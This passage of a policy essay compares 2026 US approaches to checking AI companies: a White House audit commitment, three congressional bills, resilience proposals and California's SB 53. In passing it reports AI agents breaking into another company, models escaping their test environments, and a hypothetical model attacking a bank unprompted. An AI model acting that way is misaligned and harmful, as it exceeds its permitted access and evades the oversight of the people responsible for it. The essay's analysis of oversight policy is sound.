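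The government has a reasonable answer to the charge. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export controls, which are a separate power, and Anthropic's models were available again by 1 July. OpenAI agreed to a request. On this reading, the framework is voluntary, and the government has other powers over companies whose products worry it. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority. The assurance that the order created no licence may therefore have reflected this legal limit more than a promise of restraint.

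The government asks whether a company can legally refuse, while its critics ask whether it can refuse without suffering consequences. A company that has just seen a rival's product disappear has reason to doubt that it can. The text of the framework might show which test its drafters intended, but the Center for American Progress reports that the administration finished it in early August and declined to make it public.

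### Who checks the companies

By late 2026 almost every camp wanted someone to check AI companies' work. In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that included independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes this as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and the White House's AI task force set dates for four of the commitment's goals. The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The dates make a vague promise easier to check, but a company that misses them breaks no law.

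Three proposals in Congress would give outside checks legal force. They differ a good deal, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise evaluations of advanced AI, allow the government to block dangerous models, and let states keep their own stronger laws.

| Proposal | Who would check a model | Distinctive feature | Backers |
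|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitment | Auditors whom the companies hire | No legal force | The administration and six companies |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Companies need approval before a release | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government sets safety standards and can limit how fast capabilities grow | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |

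People who now agree on independent audits would disagree about what to do with the results. Suppose an auditor finds that a new model can break into a bank's network. Under the White House commitment, the company could release the model anyway. Under the MONITOR Act, it would need approval, which it might not get. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could stop the release, and the company might be liable if it went ahead and the model attacked the bank unprompted.

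The SAFE AI Act's sponsors support the same draft for different reasons. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, who represents Utah, wants clear rules for companies and room for her state to set safeguards. Jacobs, a Californian who wants stricter laws, and Maloy, who values Utah's independence, can therefore both oppose overriding the states. But Maloy is the only Republican backing the Act so far, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

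It would give some of its strongest powers to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Trump administration removed "safety", a word Republicans disliked, from the name but kept the organisation and its capacity to evaluate models.

The FRONTIER Act has lost its bipartisan sponsorship. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first version in July, with independent audits and transparency reports for large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte isn't named on Trahan's revised bill. He may have found it too strict, but Trahan says they are still talking, so his absence is weak evidence of a break.

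Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### Resilience as a common aim

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would start from society's ability to withstand and recover from whatever harm AI causes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this slower adaptation will set the pace of AI's effects.

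Each camp has a reason to support resilience. Fixing the software that runs hospitals, for example, would protect patients now, make a catastrophic attack harder, close an opening for foreign spies and leave companies free to release what they like. An earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar case for measures that need no extraordinary government intervention.

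The same essay considers why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. One explanation, from Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is that too few organisations invest because the costs fall on a few of them while the benefits spread across society. "Prevention" in English health policy faced a similar problem. The catastrophic-risk camp would also be unlikely to accept resilience as a substitute for limits on dangerous models, because recovery from extinction is impossible. Resilience is more promising as a joint budget request than as a way to settle the argument over regulation.

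### How much the wording mattered

Between his first California bill and SB 53, Wiener changed the substance as well as the framing. He moved the emphasis from safety to transparency, dropped the audits and adopted the advice of the governor's own experts, and industry lobbyists obtained further cuts. Any of these changes could have secured Newsom's signature. OpenAI opposed SB 53 despite its gentler framing, and asked for a stronger law only after its own agents had broken into another company. This suggests that the break-in changed OpenAI's position, or at least its estimate of what it could oppose without repercussions.

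Audits are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Newsom vetoed a bill that required them in 2024, and Wiener left them out in 2025. By the end of 2026, Newsom, the White House and six companies all supported some version of them. The word "audit" was available throughout, so a better name can't explain the change. In November, Newsom began his case for stricter rules by citing dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. Bullock likewise dates the White House's shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

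Interests also help explain who wants which audit. A company may welcome an auditor it can choose if the alternative is a government evaluator in its office. In October Politico published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. A company might also promote a weaker bill because it doubts that Congress will pass a stronger one, and the draft alone is not enough to establish which motive mattered more. But the draft shows a developer trying to influence the exact measures while publicly supporting regulation in general, much as Yandle's bootleggers would.

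Framing may still have affected which measures people supported. The summer's incidents were break-ins, so the national security camp could treat them as attacks, the present-harms camp as corporate negligence and the catastrophic-risk camp as a loss of control. Each description supports some kind of outside check, and no camp had to accept another camp's description. A different kind of AI failure, such as a model that slowly put thousands of people out of work, might not have brought them together.
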